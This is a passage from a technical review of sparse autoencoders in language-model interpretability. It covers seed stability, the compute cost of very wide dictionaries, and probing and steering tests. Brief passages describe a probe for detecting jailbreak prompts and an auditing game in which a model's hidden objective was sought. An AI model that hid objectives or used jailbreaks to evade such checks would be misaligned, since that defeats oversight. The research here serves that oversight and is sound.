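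In SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, 94 percent of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another of the same width, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles). Those SAEs used the older penalty on the total size of the scores.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched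 those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Study | Model | Width | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | several | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |

Across nine sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the run it was compared with had nothing similar. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable latents that another of the same width would find.

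Wider dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, whereas we would expect more overlap if they were approaching a complete list of features. But some of the disagreement could be due to undertraining. Paulo and Belrose trained all widths on the same number of tokens, and longer training increased the overlap. Wider dictionaries also add rare latents, which get few training examples each, and the latents that activated least often were the least likely to recur. Gemma Scope can't be used to measure overlap across seeds, because Google initialized all its dictionaries from the same one.

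In the largest follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens, so undertraining doesn't fully explain the instability.

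The selection rule strongly affected how many latents were unstable. At a similar number of active latents, the older penalty left only 0.3 percent of latents unstable, but it explained less of the variance (0.83, against 0.89 for TopK). Allowing more active latents under TopK improved reconstruction but made more latents unstable. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 94 percent in the first row of the table and the lower figures.

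Removing unstable latents affected reconstruction error and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This held even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for unstable latents activating less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent for stable ones, because unstable latents often respond to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word.

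But taken together, the unstable latents of one run covered nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, so they were not random. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents covered. Each run seems to describe the same region with different directions, much as two maps of the same place might use different axes. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

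Curved features would have a similar effect. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can divide a manifold into patches in many equally good ways, so different seeds may give different sets of latents. An unmatched latent in a second run therefore shouldn't automatically count as a feature that the first run missed, because it may be another way of describing something the first run already covered.

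The stable half of the latents is at least evidence of something real in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, even though many of the latents still scored as interpretable on an automated test.

### Rare features or structure that latents describe badly

The leftover error may consist of rare features that a wider dictionary would eventually find, or of structure that a sum of a few fixed directions can't express well.

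Wider dictionaries have latents for things that narrower ones miss. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 had no similar latent. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's raw error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger one. The shrinking linear error in Gemma is consistent with this, as are the rarer cities and elements in Claude's wider dictionaries. But each doubling of the GPT-2 dictionaries' width reduced the error by less. The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, cut it by 18 percent, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, cut it by 6 percent. The GPT-2 dictionaries were all trained on 300 million tokens, which may have limited the widest ones.

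The curvature results support the second reading, as does the part of Gemma's error that stays flat while width grows 64-fold. The unstable latents suggest that directions can poorly describe even the regions an SAE covers. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often split a manifold into redundant fragments while reconstructing it well, so a low error doesn't guarantee a sensible set of latents.

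A method that switches on whole groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single latents may do better than an SAE. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained ten such models on artificial data with known shapes, changing only the random seed. Each segment, sphere, helix and torus was almost always captured by a single block. Results for other shapes varied from run to run, but each had exactly one block to itself in at least one of the ten. This suggests that some of what SAEs scatter across many latents can be recovered as a unit, though nobody has shown how much of a language model's leftover error blocks would remove.

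Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear error when it approximates the features it has learned, so some of the leftover error may not reflect structure in the model. They tested their method on artificial activations built from a real SAE's latents, with known amounts of noise added. The method could mostly distinguish noise in the activations from noise in the reconstruction. It failed on sums of random vectors, so its success depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

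In terms of error, the second reading fits layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B better. At 1 million latents, absent features account for only 0.033 of the total error of 0.219, or about 15 percent. The number of absent features could still be enormous, because rare features add so little error. Suppose a feature occurs once in a billion tokens and accounts for 1 percent of an activation's variance when it does. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the normalized error by one part in 100 billion. An error of 0.033 could therefore come from about 3.3 billion such features, with only about three of them active on the average token.

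## What a frontier-scale dictionary would cost

Finding billions of rare features would take a dictionary with billions of latents. The computation needed to train a dictionary grows faster than its number of latents, because a larger dictionary also needs more training text. Under plausible assumptions, training a billion-latent dictionary for a single layer would take roughly as much computation as training some frontier models of 2026.

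### Counting the operations

Each latent has d encoder weights and d decoder weights, where d is the length of an activation. Scoring one activation takes a multiplication and an addition per encoder weight, which is 2nd operations for n latents. If the software treats every latent as active, training repeats a calculation of this size six times per token:

1. The encoder computes the scores.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation.
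3. The error gives a correction for each decoder weight.
4. The error gives a correction for each score.
5. Those score corrections give a correction for each encoder weight.
6. They also give a correction for the learned offset.

Over T training tokens, the total is

operations ≈ 12 · n · d · T

Developers use the same rule for language models, six operations per weight per token, and an SAE has 2nd weights.

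Only the first step has to involve every latent. The selection step sets all but k scores to zero, so the other five steps can skip the inactive latents. Gao and colleagues wrote low-level programs, called sparse kernels, that do this. When k is tiny compared with n, the total approaches 2ndT, a sixth of the dense figure. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's scoring took up much of the computation in practice. Their extra loss term for reviving dead latents added only about 10 percent.

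The dense formula closely matches Google's measurements from training the SAEs for Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for an SAE with 131,072 latents on the 9B model, where d is 3,584, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, using 50.8 percent of their capacity. By the formula, such a batch takes 2.3 × 10^13 operations, which is 52 percent of capacity at the rated speed of 123 trillion operations per second per chip.

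### From 16 million latents to a billion

The GPT-4 dictionary had 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's d, so the table uses 8,192 as an illustration. Doubling d would double every operation count.

The number of training tokens is the larger uncertainty. Gao and colleagues measured it growing as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, a billion latents would need about 570 billion tokens. They expected that it must eventually grow in proportion to n, which would raise the requirement to about 2.4 trillion.

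| Latents | Growth in tokens | Tokens | Dense training | Encoder scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | (actual run) | 40 billion | 7 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^22 |
| 1 billion | as n^0.65 | 570 billion | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 1 billion | as n | 2.4 trillion | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 1 trillion | as n^0.65 | 51 trillion | 5 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^29 |
| 1 trillion | as n | 2,400 trillion | 2 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^31 |

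Training compute grows as n^1.65 or n^2, where n is the number of latents, depending on how fast the number of training tokens is assumed to grow. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs 45 or 100 times as much compute. With dense training and the slower token growth, a billion-latent dictionary would take ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 accelerators about 130 days at half their rated speed. A trillion latents are out of reach under either assumption, since even the slower growth would require more than three times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

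These figures are probably too low, because they are based on a run that hadn't converged. Training a dictionary of 16.8 million latents to convergence would have taken more than 40 billion tokens, and a dictionary of a billion latents would take proportionally more.

Dead latents increase the training compute further. If 65 percent of latents die, as in the largest Claude dictionary, getting a billion live ones takes about 6 to 8 times as much compute as it would if none died, because the dictionary must be wider and train on more tokens. At the 7 percent OpenAI reported, the increase would be only 13 to 16 percent.

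Researchers also usually train more than one dictionary. Google released about five versions of each Gemma dictionary, with different numbers of active latents, because nobody knows in advance which number is best. OpenAI and Anthropic tuned their learning rates on small runs and extrapolated to the large ones. This avoids repeating the largest run but leaves it less well tuned.

### Memory and storage

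With d at 8,192, a billion latents have 16 trillion weights, which take up 66 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Training needs more memory because Adam, the optimization method that both OpenAI and Google used, keeps two running averages for every weight, and Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights themselves. The weights and these three sets of averages would fill 262 terabytes, the memory of about 3,300 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

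The encoder's scores also take up memory until the selection step discards most of them. Gao and colleagues processed 131,072 tokens at a time. With a billion latents, a batch that size would produce 131 trillion scores, which would take up another 262 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Smaller batches would reduce this, but large batches helped the team spread the work across many accelerators. They had already split their 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts. Finding the k largest scores required communication between all the parts, since any part could hold some of them.

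Activations also need disk space if researchers generate them in advance. At 4 bytes per number, one layer's activations would fill 19 petabytes for 570 billion tokens and 78 petabytes for 2.4 trillion. Using 2-byte numbers would halve the storage. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used them for its dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B and noted that Google had seen similar performance with either precision.

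Lieberum and colleagues stored the model's activations because they wanted to train many dictionaries on them. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Reading them fast enough was difficult, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B required more than a gibibyte of data per second. The team therefore built shared servers that supplied several training runs at once.

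Generating activations accounts for a much smaller share of the computation when the dictionary is very wide. Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. For Gemma 2 9B that is about 18 billion operations, roughly three times what it takes to train a 131,072-latent SAE on the resulting activation. For a frontier model with, say, 100 billion active parameters, it is 200 billion operations, while training a dense billion-latent dictionary takes about 98 trillion. Generating fresh activations would then add only about 0.2 percent to the computation, or a little over 1 percent with sparse kernels. Storing activations is a large expense for today's dictionaries, but a billion-latent dictionary could be trained on fresh activations instead.

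### Compared with the cost of a frontier model

For comparison, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A LessWrong user reported a clarification that this figure includes training after pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

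A billion-latent dictionary at one layer would therefore take between 10^25 and more than 2 × 10^26 operations. That would be expensive, but a leading laboratory could afford it. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, as saying that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million and took fewer than 10^26 operations, each 10^25 operations cost at least $3 million. At that rate, the cheapest case in the table would cost at least about $3 million, and the most expensive billion-latent case at least $70 million.

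In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model, and wrote that this "won't be tenable". With a billion latents for each of 100 layers, the total would be between about 9 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^28 operations. That supports their judgement if each layer really needs a billion latents.

The formula also gives the dictionary size that a fixed compute budget allows. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations and uses another tenth of that to train dictionaries with sparse kernels. It could train between 500 million and a billion latents at one layer, or about 50 to 65 million at each of 100 layers. By the frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries, the 100-layer version would have enough latents per layer for concepts that occur about once in 50 million tokens, if few latents die. So a serious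 but feasible effort would probably capture somewhat rarer concepts than the 2024 dictionaries did, and do so at every layer, but it would still miss concepts that occur once in a billion tokens.

### What developers have trained so far

Since 2024, the published record shows more growth in the number of layers and models than in the width of any one dictionary.

| Dictionaries | Language model | Latents | Other reported figures |
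|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 34 million at one layer | at least 65% of variance explained |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | up to 16 million at one layer | 40 billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, part of 27B) | up to 1 million per dictionary, over 30 million in all | 4 to 16 billion tokens each, about 20 pebibytes stored |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama-3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 per dictionary | 256 dictionaries |
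| *Circuit Tracing*, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million across all layers | each latent can write to many layers |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | many dictionaries | over 1 trillion weights, about 110 petabytes stored |

Gemma Scope has the best-documented compute. Lieberum and colleagues say it used over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so the suite took more than 6 × 10^22. Applying 12ndT to every width, layer and token count the team listed gives about 1.2 × 10^22 for one copy of each dictionary, or about 6 × 10^22 for five copies. The five-copy estimate is close to the reported figure, so the formula works for a whole project as well as for a single batch.

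By the same formula, dense training of the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary would have taken about as much compute as Google's entire suite of more than 2,000 dictionaries. With sparse kernels, OpenAI's run took closer to 10^22 FLOP. Training many narrow dictionaries takes little compute because each latent is trained only on its own dictionary's tokens.

Gemma Scope 2 was, as far as Google DeepMind (2025) knew, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. A single dictionary with a billion latents and d = 8,192 would have about 16 times as many weights as all of Gemma Scope 2.

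*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder reads the input to one of the model's processing blocks and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace a series of near-copies at successive layers.

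Each cross-layer latent needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it writes to. With L layers and equal numbers of latents at each, the average latent has (L + 1)/2 sets of decoder weights plus one set of encoder weights. For a model with 36 layers, that is 19.5 sets in total, compared with 2 for an SAE latent. Thirty million cross-layer latents would use as much memory as about 290 million SAE latents. Computation need not rise nearly as much, because sparse kernels use only the decoders of active latents.

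Researchers outside the big laboratories often settle for one transcoder per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used an existing set for Qwen3 with 163,840 latents per layer. Anthropic's 2026 study of line breaks used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. The widest dictionary in the table is the first one, from May 2024. Cost is an obvious reason the later ones are no wider, but researchers also wanted to trace computations from layer to layer, which requires dictionaries at many layers more than a single very wide one.

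### Labels and new models

After training a dictionary, researchers still have to label its latents. A language model can write the labels, and a second step tests whether each label predicts where the latent activates in other text.

In 2024, Juang, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The savings came mostly from cheaper ways to test the labels. At the same price per latent, a billion labels would cost about $870,000 with Llama or $5.7 million with Claude. That is comparable to the low end of the training cost, and falling prices for language models should reduce it.

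But rare latents are harder to label than average. Collecting 20 examples of a latent that activates once in a billion tokens requires running the model and the encoder on about 20 billion tokens. Running the encoder on those tokens for all one billion latents takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is small compared with training.

The quality of the labels is a bigger concern. Gao and colleagues described a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored high on an older automated test, because the test mostly rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the latent activates and hardly penalized them for covering other cases. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as latents become rarer and more specific. Checking for overly broad explanations with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used a much cheaper method that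 can express only simple patterns of words. A billion cheaply produced labels might therefore be much less informative than a few million from today's dictionaries.

Templeton and colleagues saw an advantage in paying once to train a sparse autoencoder with millions of latents, instead of building a new dataset for every concept someone wants to find. However, each newly pretrained model needs its own autoencoder, because directions learned from its predecessor's activations generally have no meaning in the new model's.

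Further training of the same model is a milder change. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models usually also work on the chat models made from them. A laboratory might therefore train one dictionary per pretrained model and update it for each later version at much lower cost. It is less clear whether that is enough for safety work, because the features of most interest may be the few that the later training introduced.

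### Savings that leave the exponent alone

Some methods reduce the compute a dictionary needs by a fixed factor at every width. Sparse kernels are the best example because they don't reduce quality. They can save at most a factor of six, because the encoder still has to score every latent. Gao and colleagues reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, but that difference includes gains from other engineering work. Anyone planning a billion latents would use sparse kernels from the start, so the last column of the cost table is more realistic.

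Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so they can share a dictionary. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one SAE per group of layers instead of one per layer. If 100 layers form 20 groups, and each shared dictionary needs no more latents or tokens than a single-layer one, total training compute falls by a factor of five. The shared dictionary may fit each layer less well, and it can make it harder to see the changes between layers that researchers want to study.

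Replaying stored activations saves disk space but not training operations, because the number of training steps stays the same. Koriagin and colleagues cut storage by 8 to 64 times in most of their settings, with negligible loss of quality. Replay would hardly help at a billion latents, though. Their results imply that a dictionary of that size needs one to three trillion distinct activations, and the budgets above contain only 0.57 to 2.4 trillion in total, which leaves little room for repeats.

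Sparse kernels and shared layers together might save a factor of 30. If the cost grows as n^1.65 or n^2, the same money would then train a dictionary five to eight times as wide, which by the frequency rule reaches concepts five to eight times rarer. The extra width would lower the removable reconstruction error by only about a quarter, because under GPT-4's joint law at k = 32, halving that error takes 71 times the width, at between 1,100 and 5,000 times the cost.

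### Savings that could change the exponent

A larger improvement would require a dictionary whose computation per token doesn't grow in proportion to its width. Gao and colleagues suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models, as did Templeton and colleagues. In this design, the dictionary consists of many smaller SAEs, called experts. A small network called a router sends each activation to one expert, and only that expert computes its latents.

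With M experts of equal size, the router takes about 2dM operations per token and the chosen expert's encoder takes 2dn/M. The sum is smallest when M is the square root of n. A billion latents would then be split into about 31,600 experts of 31,600 latents each, and scoring would take about 16,000 times fewer operations than in an ordinary SAE. Training compute would grow as n^1.15 or n^1.5, instead of n^1.65 or n^2. If the number of experts stayed fixed as the dictionary grew, training compute would fall only by a constant factor and the exponents would not improve. With M at the square root of n, the encoder would need so little compute that running the language model to produce activations would account for most of the total, at about 10^23 operations for 570 billion tokens and 100 billion active parameters.

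Mudide, Engels and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small in their 2024 paper *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. Their Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs trained with the same compute, but did worse than TopK SAEs of the same width, partly because several experts learned copies of the same latent. Each expert needs its own latents for whatever is common in the activations it receives. If each of the 31,600 experts needed the same 10,000 general latents, about 316 million of the billion latents would be copies.

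This duplication would grow with the number of experts, so the ideal exponent is unlikely to hold in practice. The design also doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because every expert's weights must still be stored. Still, it is the only one of these proposals with a clear way to reach a billion latents at every layer using less compute than the model. A test with thousands of experts would show how much of the saving remains.

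A training method that raised the width exponent from 0.163 to 0.2 would reduce the increase in width needed to halve the removable error from 71-fold to 32-fold, and the increase in compute from 1,100–5,000-fold to 300–1,000-fold. TopK already steepened the curve compared with the older penalty, so further gains are possible. But a lower error wouldn't guarantee more useful latents.

An SAE that learned from fewer examples would instead need fewer training tokens. Templeton and colleagues hoped that an SAE could learn rare features from less data by using gradients, which measure how much each part of an activation affects the model's output. If this reduced the number of examples needed per latent by a constant factor, the exponent would stay the same.

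### Dictionaries for one subject

Specialised dictionaries avoid most of this compute because they are trained on data where otherwise rare concepts are common. By the frequency rule, a concept with frequency f needs about 1/f live latents. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the number of training tokens also grows as 1/f. Compute then grows as 1/f², so finding a concept that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much compute.

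Because training compute grows with the square of the dictionary's width, researchers can reduce it sharply by enriching the training text. In the earlier example, raising a topic's share of the text from one token in a million to one in a hundred cut the width from a billion latents to 100,000. The number of training tokens falls by the same factor of 10,000, from 2.4 trillion to 240 million. Dense training then takes 2 × 10^18 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, which is few enough that the quadratic growth hardly matters.

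The enriched collection needs 2.4 million tokens on the topic. If one token in a million of ordinary text is on the topic, finding them means searching 2.4 trillion tokens. Searching that much text takes far less compute than training on it, and synthetic text can fill gaps, as in Anthropic's work on biological weapons.

In principle, software could sort all text into a million topics and train a small dictionary on each, so that nobody had to choose the topics in advance. By the same arithmetic, this would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the number needed to train the single large dictionary. But the million dictionaries would have 100 billion latents in total, and most would be duplicates because 99 percent of each dictionary's training text would be general. The dictionaries also wouldn't help with concepts such as deception, which can occur in text on any topic, so sorting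 by topic wouldn't make them common in any dictionary's training text.

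## Tests of what incomplete dictionaries can do

Whether a billion latents are worth the money depends on what a smaller dictionary fails to do, which varies by use. A researcher may want to find some latent relevant to a problem, explain why a model produced one output, or certify that a model contains nothing dangerous. Most tests so far check a simpler ability, which is whether latents can detect or control a concept the researcher has already named.

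### Detecting a concept named in advance

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on labelled activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE version could use only one latent or a few. The team expected this version to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

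They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to make a model ignore its safety training). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with other jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

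The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single latent failed to fit even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 latents fit the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but transferred worse to the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the gap comes from information the SAE loses. A linear probe's AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. A wider dictionary would reconstruct more and might recover part of this loss. Smith and colleagues listed missing directions among several possible causes, but their main results don't compare dictionaries of different widths.

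The team tried two changes that should have helped if the problem was a missing latent. They reset some of the latents before the extra training, in case the existing ones were all already used for other concepts. They also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data, because the frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries implies that a concept is more likely to get a latent if it is more common. Neither change made a clear difference, although the team suspected that their measurements were noisy.

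Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, all for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page, or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

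Researchers tested whether SAE probes improve results when added to other methods. They chose the best method for each task on held-out validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabelled, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

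Dictionary width made little difference to performance. Averaged over all tasks and settings, the narrower dictionaries did very slightly better. Dictionaries with more active latents per token did better at every width, and so did probes that could use more latents.

This is consistent with the finding that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. A probe that can combine 128 latents may not need one dedicated to its concept, and many of the 113 tasks involve common concepts such as sports, US states and happy tweets. An SAE's reconstruction also can't contain more information than the activation it came from, so extra width can help a probe only by preserving more of that information or arranging it so that the right pattern is easier to learn.

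Marks made a related objection to the DeepMind experiment. He expected that even a perfect SAE, with no latent missing, might not produce probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and gives little evidence about whether the dictionary was complete. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAE probes to come a close second, but that such a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

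The gap is real, but the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues makes too few latents an unlikely explanation for it.

### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can also change what a model writes by pushing its activations along a latent's direction while it generates text, which is called steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with latents to simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

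The simplest baseline was a prompt telling the model to include the concept. Another was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. The team also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
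| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Missing latents can't explain these results, because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of the SAEs' own latents. For detection, the labels seem to be the main problem. Choosing the latent with labelled examples rather than by its label closed about 90 percent of the detection gap to difference-in-means, but it didn't improve steering.

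The dictionaries had 16,000 latents for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. The wider dictionaries detected concepts less well (0.645 on average, against 0.745) and steered equally badly. The models and layers also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it provides no evidence that the extra latents improved detection or steering.

Selecting latents more carefully did improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, again used dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, but created their own labels for the latents. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through the model and matched each latent to the user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted its activity. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as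 the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*, but less well than prompting.

The gain required no extra width. But Jørgensen and Hansen considered only tags with at least 50 posts, which they suggested may have favoured popular topics that an SAE is likely to learn. Their result shows that the best latents in a dictionary of this size are good, but it does not show how many rare concepts the dictionary lacks.

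Finding a direction for a concept is also very cheap when someone can name the concept. *AxBench* used 144 training examples per concept, which cost about $0.008 to generate. At that price, examples for a billion concepts would cost about $8 million, within the range estimated above for training a billion-latent dictionary at one layer. But someone would first have to list the billion concepts, and finding those concepts is the purpose of training a dictionary.

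### Finding something nobody had named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have a mixed record because some tasks start from a known concept and others require finding one. In the probing and steering tests, the researcher supplies a concept, such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and the method has to act on it. SAEs have done well in tasks where the researcher needs to find the concepts, such as learning what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE trained on headlines supplies thousands of candidates, among them protest, economic inequality and cats, and the researcher can check which ones predict engagement. Researchers can't train a linear probe for this task until they have chosen a concept.

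An incomplete dictionary can be very useful for discovery, because one good finding has value even if the dictionary missed ten others. While preparing its data, the DeepMind team found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set consisted entirely of instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data before the main test, and the correction also helped the linear probe that went on to beat the SAEs.

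Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In the million-latent dictionary, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and in many of these cases the label was wrong. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong.

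In both cases, however, an ordinary linear probe led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran the punctuation probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it again responded most strongly on punctuation. The advantage of SAEs in discovery is therefore less certain than Peng and colleagues' distinction suggests. A probe still needs a labelled dataset, but a researcher looking for flaws in a dataset already has one.

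Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, raised the same issue. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, had been a good baseline in the game. He took this mostly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized, and less as evidence against SAEs in particular. Another researcher in the discussion thought it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor a large upfront investment.

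Marks also expects only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to come from discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where the problem is known but no data isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to use gender as a shortcut. If the classifier runs on latents, a person can read the latents' labels and switch off the ones about gender, without a dataset that separates gender from profession. Deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, so the example doesn't yet show that latents are necessary.

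This kind of editing requires a more complete dictionary than discovery does, because a missing latent for an obscure gender cue would leave part of the shortcut in place. But the dictionary only needs latents for whatever the classifier uses, so it can omit unrelated details such as individual coffee shops in San Francisco.

A wider dictionary offers more candidates, so the number of discoveries may well rise with width. These examples don't measure by how much.

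### Explaining one output with the model's own neurons

To explain an output, researchers often look for the circuit that produces it, ideally one with few units. They have used SAE latents as the units because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the dictionary is needed.

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and then mixes them into a shorter output. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed outputs as the baseline for SAEs, but the team used the neurons themselves. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates a pressure, absent for the outputs, for meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons.

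The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The procedure had three steps:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for "are" over "is".
2. Keep the units with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activity.
3. Measure how much of the preference remains.

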